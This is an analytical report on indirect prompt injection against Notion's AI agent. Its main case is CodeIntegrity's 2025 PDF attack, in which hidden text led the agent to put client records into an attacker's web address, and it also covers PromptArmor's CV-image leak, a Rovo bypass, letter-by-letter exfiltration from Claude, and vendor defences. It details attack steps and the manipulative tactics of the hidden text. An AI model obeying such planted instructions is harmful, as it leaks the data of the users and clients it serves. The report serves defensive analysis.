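# The September 2025 demonstration that a poisoned PDF could make Notion's AI agent leak private data

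## What could Notion's new agent do, and why can a document give it orders?

In September 2025 the security firm CodeIntegrity published a demonstration of an attack on the AI agent in Notion, a workplace app for documents and databases. Hidden text in a PDF led the agent to put private client records into a web address on a server the attacker controlled. Notion had released the agent on 18 September as the main feature of version 3.0, and CodeIntegrity's Abi Raghuram published the write-up within a day or so. The test was staged with sample data, and no real theft by this method is publicly known.

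An agent is a language model that plans steps and carries them out by calling tools, which are functions such as a search of a company's files or the web.

### Notion 3.0 and its two kinds of agent

Notion already had an AI assistant, which co-founder Akshay Kothari described in *Introducing Notion 3.0* as good for quick answers and for editing a single page. The new agent was meant to take on whole jobs. Notion's release notes promised that "Anything you can do in Notion, your Agent can do for you", including over 20 minutes of multi-step work at a stretch (Kothari's post says "up to 20 minutes") and changes to hundreds of pages at once. In one of Kothari's examples, a user asks the agent to compile customer feedback from Slack, Notion and email. The agent searches all three, builds a database of the findings and notifies the user when it has finished. Users could choose the underlying model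 from options that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the model in CodeIntegrity's test.

The agent drew information from the user's workspace, the web, and outside services such as Slack, Google Drive and GitHub, which it reached through connectors (links that let the agent read or act in another service). Notion said it did this "always within your permissions", so an agent working for a junior employee could not open the payroll page if that employee could not. The same release added permissions for single database rows, so a company could hide individual records from some of its staff.

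Those controls do limit who can read what, but they don't govern where the contents go afterwards. If a sales manager who is allowed to see the client list asks the agent for help, the agent can read the list too without failing a permission check.

Notion used the name "Agent" for two products, but in September 2025 customers could buy only the personal Agent, which acts when its user asks. Custom Agents were to run on a schedule or a trigger, "even while you're asleep", and whole teams would be able to share them, but Notion offered only a sign-up link and said they were coming "soon". Fortune (2026) reported that they reached customers in 2026. The personal Agent can access what its user can access, whereas a Custom Agent has its own permissions, which its owners grant resource by resource, according to Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions*.

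CodeIntegrity attacked the personal Agent, but the introduction to its post conflates the two products, as did some of the coverage. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) said users could set the new agents to run on schedules or triggers, although the same site's launch report, *Notion 3.0 introduces AI "agents" for documents, workflows, and team automation*, had correctly described that ability as still in development. The mistake makes the demonstration sound worse than it was, because somebody had to upload the PDF and ask for a summary. An agent that starts on a trigger might read a poisoned file without anyone asking it to, but Notion was not yet selling one.

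### How an agent reads and acts

Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described the cycle that he places at the heart of every AI agent. His subject was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Notion's software will differ in its details. Applied to a user who uploads a report and asks for a summary, the cycle goes roughly like this:

1. The agent's software assembles a prompt. It contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the user's request.
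2. The software converts the prompt into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and runs the model on them. The model produces more tokens.
3. That output is either a reply to the user or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the input for it.
4. If it is a tool call, the software runs the tool and appends the result to the prompt.
5. The model runs again on the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until the output is a reply.

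The report's text enters the prompt either with the request or as the output of a file-reading tool. It is then part of the same sequence as everything else in the prompt.

The model only writes text. The software around it opens files or contacts servers when part of that text has the form of a tool call. Everything the model writes depends on all the text before it, including the report, and without that dependence it could not summarise the report. Forbidding documents from ever affecting which tool the agent uses next would make the agent less useful. If someone notes on a project page that the budget has moved to another page, for example, the agent should look there.

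### Indirect prompt injection

An attacker can exploit this openness by planting instructions in content that a model will read, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. This is called indirect prompt injection, "indirect" because the attacker never types anything into the victim's chat. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve the CV for interview.

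The idea was well over two years old when Notion 3.0 came out. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced it in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and tested it on real products, including the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page a user had open. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. The team compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and listed data theft through assistants that read email among the likely consequences.

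Developers do try to mark which words are orders and which are material to work on. Each item in a Codex prompt has a role, which Bolin lists in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Agents commonly have a further label for the output of tools, and developers train their models to give the higher roles more weight. But a model follows this ranking only because it was trained to. In a database that uses parameterised queries, by contrast, the engine keeps a customer's input separate from the command and cannot run anything the customer types. David C points out that a language model has no such division, because internally "there is only ever 'next token'".

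In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how little role labels affect where a model takes a text to come from. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which label a passage had. Because the wording was identical each time, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on that activity. They then relabelled real users' messages as tool output. Across four models, the classifier still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user, because the models were recognising users by their style of writing.

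The same measure predicted whether attempts to steal data would succeed. Ye and colleagues hid a command to upload a secret file in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They kept the command fixed and varied only the text around it, which in some versions said that the command came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack worked 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most.

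Claude Sonnet 4 was not among the models they tested, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the Notion attack would work. In another of their tests, by contrast, a plain fake user command in a web page succeeded at most 2% of the time against five of six OpenAI models and 26% of the time against the sixth. An attacker can put orders in a document but cannot count on the agent following them. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) therefore treats the presence of an injection and the success of an attack as separate events.

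Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved that for models of the usual design it cannot. The part of their argument that bears most directly on Notion concerns provenance, meaning whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. Take the model's internal representations of trusted text and of untrusted text, and let TV be the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. If both kinds of text are equally common, then even the best possible classifier mistakes one for the other at a rate of

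$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}).$$

With a distance of 0.98, that is one error in a hundred. The rate reaches zero only if the distributions do not overlap at all. They certainly overlap at the model's input, because a word such as "write" has the same representation whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network, where context has changed the representations, the overlap is an assumption of the proof, though the measurements by Ye and colleagues make it plausible.

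The theorem rules out perfection but allows very low error rates. It doesn't cover systems in which software outside the model decides whether to allow a tool call.

OpenAI has come to much the same view from practice, writing in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Newer models resist it better, but not completely. In October 2026, OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13% against indirect injection and 99.99% against direct injection (Cross, 2026). These benchmark scores don't measure how often real-world leaks occur, but an attacker can make repeated attempts by sending more than one PDF.

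### The lethal trifecta

An injected instruction can do only as much damage as the agent's tools allow. If an agent can only summarise, the worst result is a bad summary. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, published *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) in June 2025, three months before Notion 3.0 was released. By his rule, an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Notion 3.0 had all three.

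The private data was the workspace and whatever the user had connected to it. People buy the agent for its access to this data, and the permission rules let it read everything its user can.

Every file from outside the company brought in untrusted content. In its getting-started guide, Notion suggests uploading a vendor's contract as a PDF and having the Agent turn it into a tracker of dates and payments. This sensible use puts text written by another company into the prompt. Web pages and any emails or bug reports that strangers can send to a connected service also bring in outside text.

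The ability to communicate externally is the hardest of the three to notice, because nothing in Notion 3.0 had that name. The agent could send information out through its web-search tool, functions.search, which accepted full web addresses as well as search terms. A request for a web page sends the address to the server that hosts the page, along with any client's name the address contains. Notion currently lists sharing pages and changing their permission levels among the things the Agent can't do, but those restrictions alone wouldn't stop information from leaving this way. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as a way to communicate externally, even if it only loads an image. The web-search tool therefore supplied two parts of the trifecta on its own, because it could both bring information in and send it out.

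The day after the release, Willison's note *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents* classed Raghuram's demonstration as a trifecta attack. The security writer Bruce Schneier repeated the three conditions in *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* and remarked that the combination is "basically the point of AI agents". He is right about the commercial difficulty, because Kothari's customer-feedback example needs both private data and messages from strangers, and giving the same agent web access adds the third condition.

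CodeIntegrity's post credits the trifecta to Willison but wrongly describes it as the combination of language-model agents, tool access and long-term memory, and The Decoder repeated the error. The mistake is easy to miss because Notion 3.0 did have a memory, which it kept in Notion pages and databases.

The two versions recommend different repairs. Removing the agent's memory would not stop the leak, because the PDF, the client list and the call to the web-search tool all belong to a single request. A company that worked from CodeIntegrity's list might therefore switch off memory and wrongly believe itself safer. Removing every route to the outside would stop the leak, even if the agent still followed the hidden text and gathered the client records. "Tool access" is also too broad a category, since a tool that searches the workspace carries very different risks from one that can contact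 any server on the internet. Willison observed that vendors, including Microsoft, Google and Slack, usually fixed earlier leaks of this type by blocking the route by which data could leave.

Memory carries a danger of its own. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that an injection which copies itself into a model's memory could persist from one session to the next, even without the document that introduced it. The attack in CodeIntegrity's test needed only one session and one way to send the client records out.

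## How did the PDF get the data out, and how good is the evidence?

CodeIntegrity published screenshots of the agent giving its web-search tool a web address containing client records. It published much less evidence that the records reached the attacker's server, and at least one reader who tried the attack doubted that they would.

### From a feedback report to a client list

CodeIntegrity made a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report and added instructions in white text on a white background. A person reading it would see only the report. But software that extracts the text would get the instructions too, because a PDF stores text separately from its colour.

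On the forum Hacker News, a reader asked whether Notion sent Claude the PDF itself or only its extracted text. Nobody answered, but later tests make extracted text the likely answer. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) tested four models in Notion on imported documents whose extracted text differed from what a person would see. All four began with the extracted text. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used nothing else, and the documents misled each of them in all 50 trials. Grok-4.6 also examined an image of the page, and the documents never misled it. These tests used different models from CodeIntegrity's, took place about a year later, and measured wrong answers, not data theft.

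CodeIntegrity's attack went as follows:

1. The user uploads the PDF and asks the agent to summarise it.
2. The agent reads the whole text, including the hidden instructions, which look like an internal work task.
3. Following those instructions, the agent reads a private page that lists the company's clients.
4. It joins the clients' details into one string and adds the string to the end of a web address on the attacker's domain.
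5. It passes the finished address to the web-search tool.

One Hacker News commenter compared the attack to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a victim's browser send a request to a site where the victim is logged in. Both attacks exploit access that the victim already has.

The attacker did not need to know much about the victim. The hidden text, which Willison quoted in his note, mentioned the client list only in general terms and left the agent to find it. The text had to specify the tool and the form of its input, but an attacker could presumably learn both from their own Notion account. The tool, functions.search, took a scope, which set where to search, and a list of queries. The hidden text set the scope to the web and gave the attacker's address as the only query.

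In the test, the user already had the PDF. Another commenter asked, "How does a random user get a document in your notion instance?" In the replies, Willison suggested emailing someone a PDF with a title that would make them want to share it with colleagues. Others pointed out that many companies upload invoices to Notion automatically, and that people import free templates made by strangers. These routes are all plausible, but CodeIntegrity tested none of them.

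### How a web address can carry data

The client page in the test held five sample records. The address that CodeIntegrity published included each company's name, industry and annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its continuing contracts). A hypothetical retailer called Example Foods that paid $50,000 a year might appear as `ExampleFoods,Retail,50000`, with the other four records following in the same form. The whole address would consist of the attacker's domain name, a slash and fifteen values.

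When a program loads a web page, it uses the domain name to find the server, then sends the server the rest of the address to identify the page. In this case the rest of the address is the client list. Web servers commonly log every address they receive, so the attacker only has to read the log. The page doesn't have to exist, since the server can log the address even if it replies with an error message. Encrypting the connection would hide the list from anyone watching the network, but not from the attacker, who owns the server.

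CodeIntegrity's example included only five records, but a web address can hold many more. Apache, a widely used web server, accepts a request line of up to 8,190 bytes by default, enough for about 200 records of 40 bytes each. The example was too short to show whether Notion's tool had a lower limit.

The attacker had requested only company names and revenue in the hidden text, but the agent sent more. CodeIntegrity did not explain the difference. The model may have copied whole rows of the table, or the published instructions may differ slightly from the ones used in the test. If the model did copy whole rows, the attacker's wording is a poor guide to how much data an attack like this would expose.

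### Why the agent may have obeyed

CodeIntegrity credited the hidden text's success to four persuasion tactics:

- **Authority:** the text presented the task as important company work.
- **Urgency:** it pressed the agent to finish the task.
- **Technical detail:** it specified the exact tool and input format, and described the attacker's server as an internal system.
- **Claims of prior approval:** it assured the agent that someone had already authorised the action. CodeIntegrity called this tactic "security theater".

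A Hacker News commenter noticed that the same list could describe a phishing email. The false description of the server as internal probably does the most to make the task look routine, because sending client data to an internal system is ordinary office work. A model that would refuse to send the records to a stranger might therefore still follow the instruction.

CodeIntegrity did not test the four tactics separately. To find out whether urgency helped, for example, it would have had to run the same instructions many times with and without the urgent wording. Ye and colleagues' results with other models make it likely that the wording mattered in Notion too, but they don't show which of the tactics helped.

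### Did the records reach the server?

The screenshots in CodeIntegrity's post show the agent calling the web-search tool with the client data in the address. They are good evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 followed the hidden text at least once. The post gives no success rate and no results for a second model, although Notion also offered GPT-5. By comparison, *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* reported ten trials of each attack on each model, and the overall success rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

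More seriously, CodeIntegrity did not publish the log of the attacker's server, which it controlled. The log would have shown whether the request arrived. Without it, a reader has to assume that the web-search tool loaded the address. The tool might instead have sent the address to a search engine as a search phrase, in which case the client data would have left Notion and reached the search company, but not necessarily the attacker.

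The Hacker News user egamirorrim raised this doubt after trying to recreate the attack. Notion searched for the address but did not seem to send any data to it, only "to the search service". Another user, yorwba, agreed that the tool did not appear to work as CodeIntegrity had described, but added that the company might have forgotten to show its logs. The attempt is weak evidence against the leak because egamirorrim did not say which model they used or how they checked for an outgoing request.

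Willison then ran his own test. He asked Notion's AI to make a new page from the contents of a web address, and his server's log recorded a request from Notion. So Notion's AI could load an address the user chose, and whoever ran the server could see the request. But Willison gave the instruction himself instead of hiding it in a PDF, and the address contained no private data. He also did not say which tool made the request. If Notion used separate tools to load pages and to search, his test would not show what functions.search did with an address.

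Experiments on other agents show that the method can work. A month after CodeIntegrity's post, *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) described an agent that could search the web and a company's internal knowledge base. White text on a web page contained instructions to fetch company secrets and add them to an address on the attacker's server. The agent then requested that address with the same web-search tool. But the researchers had built this agent themselves, so the result doesn't show how Notion's tool handled addresses.

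In December 2025, the security firm PromptArmor found that hidden text in a PDF could make Notion AI leak data, which is the closest thing to independent confirmation on Notion itself. The data left through automatic image loading rather than the web-search tool. Nobody is known to have published a full replication of CodeIntegrity's attack, and CodeIntegrity is not known to have published the missing log.

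Notion announced stronger defences in a statement that The Decoder reported on 22 September, and the published account contains no denial that the attack worked. Together with Willison's test, this makes it more likely than not that the records could reach the attacker's server. The evidence that the agent followed the PDF's instructions is much stronger, because the screenshots show it directly.

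### Notice to Notion, and CodeIntegrity's interest

Security researchers often report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it before they publish. Their write-up then usually includes a timeline, where readers can see whether the company accepted the report. CodeIntegrity's post has no timeline, and there is no public sign that it warned Notion first. Willison's note on the post appeared the day after the agent's release, so Notion had at most about a day's notice, unless CodeIntegrity had access to the agent earlier.

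That would have been too little time for Notion's usual procedure, which sets a target of ten business days for an initial assessment of flaws reported through HackerOne, a service that handles such reports. Notion's rules also ask researchers not to discuss flaws publicly without its consent. The earliest version listed on HackerOne dates from November 2025, so the rules may have been different in September. PromptArmor did use HackerOne to report its finding, on 24 December 2025, and its timeline records an acknowledgement the same day.

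The rules also put tests on accounts with real customer data out of scope, so CodeIntegrity's use of sample records was good practice. It doesn't weaken the technical result, because the agent handles a made-up client list the same way as a real one.

CodeIntegrity also had a product to sell. In the Hacker News discussion, Raghuram described the company's platform, which maps how data moves through an agent's tools and lets customers control those movements. Raghuram invited readers to get in touch by email, but did not respond in the thread to the question about server logs.

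The publicity seems to have helped CodeIntegrity. GeekWire (2026) recalled the demonstration when it reported that the company had raised $5 million from investors, bringing its total to $5.25 million. GeekWire also noted that The Economist had mentioned the firm for compromising Notion in less than four hours. The attack therefore seems to have been quick to develop, but four hours is long enough to try many versions of the hidden text and publish the one that worked.

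CodeIntegrity's commercial interest is a good reason to be wary of its broader claims about the danger of agents, but a weaker reason to doubt its screenshots. Any Notion customer could try the published instructions, so faking the result would have been a considerable risk for a young security company.

### Reports of a real theft

Some later summaries present the demonstration as an actual crime. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, describes a "security incident" in which "threat actors" stole confidential data from Notion's customers. It estimates three days of downtime and a $500,000 loss, but gives no source for either figure.

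The Aviatrix page's only source on the Notion case is Schneier's post, which explains how the attack works and calls Notion vulnerable to it. Schneier mentions no victims, criminals or losses. The page's other four references are entries in a public database of software flaws for other products, such as an email assistant called EmailGPT. Even the data it lists as potentially exposed, including names, company details and annual recurring revenue, resembles CodeIntegrity's sample records. Aviatrix also writes that the model read private information "it should not have", although the agent had only used its user's normal access. The page recommends security controls of the kind that Aviatrix sells.

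The Decoder's report was more careful. It said that CodeIntegrity had "staged a demo attack", and its headline called the leak "potential".

A later incident could add to the confusion. In June 2026, someone offered to sell what they said was a large set of Notion data online. Pyykonen (2026), in *Security update (July '26)*, reported that Notion had investigated with outside help and found that the material was fabricated.

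The other event was a real security breach at a supplier, Fireworks AI. According to Notion's notice of November 2026, intruders there may have obtained transcripts of chats with Notion AI from fewer than 1% of workspaces. The transcripts had no labels showing who wrote them and did not include the results of tool calls. Notion attributes the exposure to the intrusion at Fireworks, so it is not an example of a poisoned document making an agent leak data.

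## What did Notion change, and did the changes hold?

Notion announced new safeguards on 22 September 2025, a few days after CodeIntegrity published its demonstration. There seems to be no public retest of the original attack. But PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, published in January 2026, describes another way private data could still leak, and Notion's warning to the user came too late to stop it.

### The September safeguards

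Notion's statement, which The Decoder added to its report, described four main changes. Each could interrupt the attack at a particular point.

| Change | Point in the attack | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Wider detection of injections, including those in attachments | The agent reads the PDF's hidden text | A model's judgement |
| User approval for suspicious or model-generated links | The agent requests the attacker's address | A check that flags the link, then a user's click |
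| Central policies on when agents may open links | The agent requests the attacker's address | A fixed rule, if an administrator sets one |
| A switch that turns off agents' web access | The agent requests the attacker's address | A fixed rule, if an administrator uses it |

None of the four changes applies to the middle of the attack, in which the agent opened the client list and copied the records into a web address. That is understandable, because an agent opens pages and copies text in almost every job it does.

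Notion said its improved detection caught "a broader range of injection patterns" but gave no detection rate. Three months later, PromptArmor found that Notion AI used a language model to scan uploaded documents and trigger a warning if it classified one as malicious. An attacker can also add hidden text meant to make that model classify the document as safe.

On paper, the approval rule fits the September attack well. The agent had assembled the address itself, which made it a model-generated link, and software can detect many such links by checking whether the user ever typed them. Judging whether a link is "suspicious" is harder. Notion later promised on its help page to require approval only for "any suspicious links", so it is unclear whether the broader rule still applied to the personal Agent.

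Turning off web access is the most dependable of the four against this attack, because no wording in a PDF can make the agent use a tool it doesn't have. However, it also stops everyone in the workspace from using the agent for web research.

### What Notion leaves to its customers

In March 2026, Notion's help page on prompt injection listed roughly the same protections as the September statement. By July, Notion had added limits on which addresses agents may visit and a warning about smaller models.

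The address limits could be an improvement on an on/off switch. For example, a company could let an agent read a supplier's website without letting it contact the whole internet. But Notion doesn't explain on that page whether customers list the addresses they permit or the ones they forbid. A list of forbidden addresses would do little to stop an attacker who registers a new domain. The limits also may not cover the personal Agent. In a list of workspace AI settings from late November 2026, Notion shows only two controls for web search, one that enables it and one that requires confirmation of web requests.

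Notion also added a warning to the model menu that smaller models "may be more vulnerable to prompt injection". It recommends larger ones for sensitive data and for files from outside. This is reasonable advice, although Claude Sonnet 4, which followed the hidden text in September, was a leading model at the time. Notion's *What are Custom Agents?* also conflicts with this advice by recommending "faster, lighter models" for agents with one narrow job, because they cost less to run. Reading incoming documents is one such job, and it is where an agent is most likely to encounter an injection.

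In both versions of the help page, Notion concedes that "no system offers perfect protection against all attacks" and compares its defences to email filters for phishing. The March version also mentioned "web search tool abuse", a phrase from the title of CodeIntegrity's post, as a possible form of attack, but Notion had dropped the phrase by July.

Both versions also make Notion responsible for the security of its systems, application and network, along with "AI Agent safety". Customers are responsible for passwords, access management, data usage policies and "external content settings". The September attack involved both sets of responsibilities. The agent obeyed instructions in a PDF, which is a matter of agent safety, but it also needed web access to be on, which is presumably an external content setting. A small company with no security staff could therefore be responsible for a leak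 path it had never noticed.

This makes the default settings important, since many customers will never change them. Notion's settings page doesn't list the defaults for the two web controls, but other evidence suggests that web search is on and confirmation is off. Adversa AI's *Notion AI Agent Security Risks*, a security vendor's rating from August 2026, lists web results among the content that Notion AI takes in by default. PromptArmor included "Require confirmation for web requests" among the settings users could turn on for protection.

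The upload scan and the check on suspicious links seem to be on by default. A customer who changed no settings after September probably had these two protections, which can miss an attack, but not the one that would have prompted the user about every web request.

### The poisoned CV

PromptArmor's attack began with a CV in PDF form. The attacker had hidden instructions in the blank space between the candidate's job title and contact details, using white text one point high, with a white image on top for good measure. The user uploaded the CV and asked Notion AI to help update the candidate's notes in a hiring tracker. Then:

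1. Notion AI read the CV, including the hidden instructions.
2. It collected all the text in the hiring tracker and added it to the end of an address on the attacker's domain.
3. It inserted an image into the tracker, with that address as the image's source.
4. Notion saved the edit. The user's browser tried to load the image and so sent the address, with the hiring data in it, to the attacker's server.
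5. Notion asked the user whether they trusted the external site.

By the time the question appeared, refusing made no difference. The data included salary expectations, feedback on candidates and the company's diversity hiring goals. PromptArmor published a picture of the attacker's server log showing this data, evidence that CodeIntegrity's post lacked.

The flaw was that Notion saved the AI's edits before asking the user to approve them. Browsers load the images on a page automatically, so the data could leak even if the user refused. Notion's check did correctly flag the attacker's address, and the warning showed the hiring data inside it, so an attentive user might have realised what was happening.

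Switching off web search would probably not have helped either, because that setting controls the agent's own web access, and here the browser made the request. PromptArmor did recommend switching it off, but to keep untrusted content out of the workspace.

The test shows little about how well Notion's upload scan works, because PromptArmor made no particular effort to get past it. PromptArmor argued that an attacker could avoid the scan by putting the instructions in a web page, a Notion page or an email, none of which Notion appeared to scan.

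PromptArmor reported the flaw through HackerOne on 24 December 2025 and, when asked for a different format, resubmitted the report the same day. On 29 December it learned that the report had been closed as "Not Applicable". It published its findings on 7 January 2026. Notion got in touch that day, had a fix running that night, and told PromptArmor about the fix on 8 January.

This happened because HackerOne's staff, who sort incoming reports, had dealt with this one before it reached Notion's own team. Notion's disclosure policy, last updated in November 2025, accepts reports only through HackerOne, so PromptArmor had no other official channel to try. Notion's engineers learned of the flaw only after publication, and then fixed it in less than a day. Customers had remained exposed for the two weeks before that because the report went astray.

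The fix that Notion confirmed covers edits to documents. PromptArmor had also found that the assistant in Notion Mail, the company's email app, could leak data through images in the drafts it wrote. This risk was smaller because the assistant seemed to have access only to the Notion content the user mentioned in the request. PromptArmor's timeline lists no fix for the Notion Mail flaw.

The September attack leaked data through the web-search tool and the December attack through the browser, but the method was otherwise nearly the same. Restricting the agent's web searches doesn't prevent leaks through images, and a fix for document edits doesn't cover email drafts. If Notion blocks these routes one at a time, it has to find every feature that can cause a web request, including features it adds later.

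PromptArmor also recommended a broader fix, a Content Security Policy. This is a list, sent with a web page, of the domains the page may contact, and the browser blocks requests to any others. It would block images from unapproved domains whichever feature had inserted them. PromptArmor added that the approved image servers must not forward requests to arbitrary addresses, or an attacker could send requests through one of them. Its account doesn't describe Notion's fix, which may have been as narrow as waiting for approval before saving an edit.

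### Custom Agents

Notion 3.3, released in February 2026, introduced Custom Agents, which can start work without a user's request. In *How we built security into Custom Agents*, Keenan and Brackett call prompt injection "an unsolved problem" and write that Notion designed the system without assuming it would catch every attempt.

A new Custom Agent starts with almost no access. Its owner chooses which pages it can access, whether it can view or edit them, and which Slack channels and outside tools it can use. Software outside the model enforces these choices, so a hidden instruction can't make the agent open a page it has no access to. A Custom Agent with access only to customer feedback would have had no client list to leak.

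Each Custom Agent also has its own switch for web access. If the switch is on and the agent produces an address that was not in the original prompt, it pauses until someone approves the address, according to Notion's *Custom Agents security features*. The address in the September attack would have triggered this check, because part of it came from a PDF and the agent added the rest. The rule is also easier to apply consistently than a judgement about which links look suspicious. But it still relies on a person to decide, and that person may see the notification hours after the job began.

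How well these limits work depends on the people who set them. During Notion's internal trials, staff gave agents broad permission to write in Slack, and several times the agents posted to a company-wide channel with hundreds of members. Keenan and Brackett report that Notion responded by adding a narrower permission, which lets an agent reply only in the thread that triggered it. No attacker was involved, but the episode is good evidence that people grant more access than a job needs, even at the company that built the product.

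Notion has since let more people make these choices. In February, only workspace owners could create Custom Agents unless a company changed the setting. By September, they were available to everyone in a workspace by default, though administrators on Notion's Enterprise plan could restrict this.

An outside guest invited to edit a page cannot create a Custom Agent or normally question one, but Notion says the guest's edits may trigger an existing agent. The agent then acts with its own permissions, which can be broader than the guest's. CodeIntegrity's attacker needed an employee to upload a PDF, whereas a malicious guest could write the instructions directly into a page that an agent monitors.

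Another weakness involves other companies' tools, which agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. By default, a person must confirm each use of a tool unless it is read-only, according to Notion's *Security best practices for Agent connections*. This helps prevent unwanted refunds or deletions, but it is less useful against leaks, because a read-only tool still receives an input that whoever runs the tool can keep. The September attack leaked data through a web-search tool that only looked something up. The operators of these services also decide which of their own tools to label read-only, and Notion hasn't verified the labels on services that customers add themselves.

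By September 2026, one Custom Agent could also hand part of its job to another with different access. Suppose only the first can read the client list and only the second can access the web. Neither could carry out CodeIntegrity's attack alone, but together they might if an injection made the first pass client records to the second. Notion advises owners to give each agent only the tools and access it needs, but here an owner would also have to consider what the agents can do together.

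Every run leaves a log, and owners can reverse many of an agent's changes, for example by deleting a mistaken Slack message. They can't undo a leak, though, because they can't delete client records from an attacker's server.

### The personal Agent in late 2026

The personal Agent still has all of its user's permissions. By late November 2026 it could also post to Slack under the user's name, send email through Gmail and act in other apps through MCP. Notion says the agent asks for confirmation before sending an email, but doesn't mention confirmation for Slack posts. Posting without confirmation matters less in a channel where everyone works for the same company.

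Apart from the supplier breach at Fireworks AI, which involved no prompt injection, the main change since the September attack is that Notion offers more controls. A workspace owner still had to choose the setting that makes users confirm every web request. That confirmation would have shown the user the attacker's address before any data was sent.

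## Which limits on an agent's tools would have stopped the leak?

Stricter enforcement of Notion's permissions would not have stopped the leak, because those permissions control who can read the client list, not where its contents go. CodeIntegrity argued that role-based access control (permissions that decide which people may see or change which data) no longer fully applies to agents. That is only partly right, because permissions still limit how much an agent can leak. Suppose a company has 200 clients, and each salesperson can see only their own ten while the sales director can see them all. A poisoned PDF can make a salesperson's agent leak ten records, but it can make the director's agent leak all 200.

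Even before agents, an employee who could read a client list could usually email it to anyone, and companies relied on the employee to be suspicious if a stranger asked for it. An agent that obeys hidden text removes this safeguard. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) calls such an agent a "confused deputy", a long-standing security term for a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

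Several other limits could have interrupted the September attack, at different costs to the user.

| Limit | Effect on the September attack | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool refuses full web addresses | Blocks the request to the attacker's server | The tool can't open a link the user supplies |
| Agent automatically loads only known public addresses | Blocks the request or warns the user | Warnings about new or private pages |
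| Allow-list of destinations | Blocks the request | No open-ended web research |
| User approves each request | Blocks the request if the user refuses | Frequent interruptions |
| Separate component reads untrusted text | Keeps the hidden text away from the client list | Trouble with jobs that depend on what a document says |
| Model trained to resist | Makes success less likely | No extra steps for the user, but no guarantee |

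### Limits on web addresses

The day after Notion 3.0's release, Willison suggested the simplest fix, which was to stop the web-search tool from accepting full URLs. The tool could still send client names to the search company as search terms, but not to the attacker's server. Willison called this a short-term fix and warned that connectors to services such as GitHub, Gmail and Jira might open other routes for leaks.

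Switching off web search works only if the setting removes every tool that can open a web address. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a 2026 case in which it did not. A user uploaded a file with hidden instructions and asked Rovo, the AI agent in Atlassian's workplace products such as Jira and Confluence, to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo added the contents of tickets and documents to an address on the attacker's site and opened it. The organisation had disabled web search, but the setting removed only the search tool and left the separate tool for opening results.

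Removing Notion's web-search tool would have stopped the September attack, but a customer can't tell from a setting's name which tools it removes. An administrator could test a setting by switching off web access, asking the agent to open a page on the company's own server, and checking the server's log for the request. PromptArmor reported a flaw in Atlassian's Rovo on 23 May and published after more than two months of unanswered follow-ups, while Rovo was still vulnerable.

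A less drastic rule lets the agent open addresses but restricts where they can come from. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes Anthropic's use of such a rule for its Claude chatbot, which could open an address only if the user had typed it or a web search had returned it. This rule would block an address that the agent had assembled from a client list.

Anthropic had made one exception, for links on pages that Claude had already opened. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had exploited it with a site whose links let Claude spell out private information one letter at a time. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the exception. At one character per page load, a record such as `ExampleFoods,Retail,50000` would take 25 loads, which software can make quickly.

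OpenAI tests whether an address is already public. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the check, which works as follows:

1. A crawler, a program that scans the public web as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to load an address automatically, software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
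3. If the address is there, the agent loads it.
4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

The check looks for an address in a crawler's records, because an address that existed independently of a conversation is unlikely to contain secrets from it. The address in the September attack was new, so it would not have matched. The check could still have a weakness like the one Paul found, if an attacker got a separate page for every letter into the crawler's records beforehand. The check is meant to stop the address itself from quietly carrying data out, and doesn't establish that a page is truthful or free of injections.

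OpenAI judged a list of trusted sites insufficient. Many reputable sites redirect visitors to other addresses, so a request that starts at a trusted domain can end at an attacker's server. A short list would also block many harmless pages, and OpenAI expected these false alarms to teach people to click through warnings without thinking.

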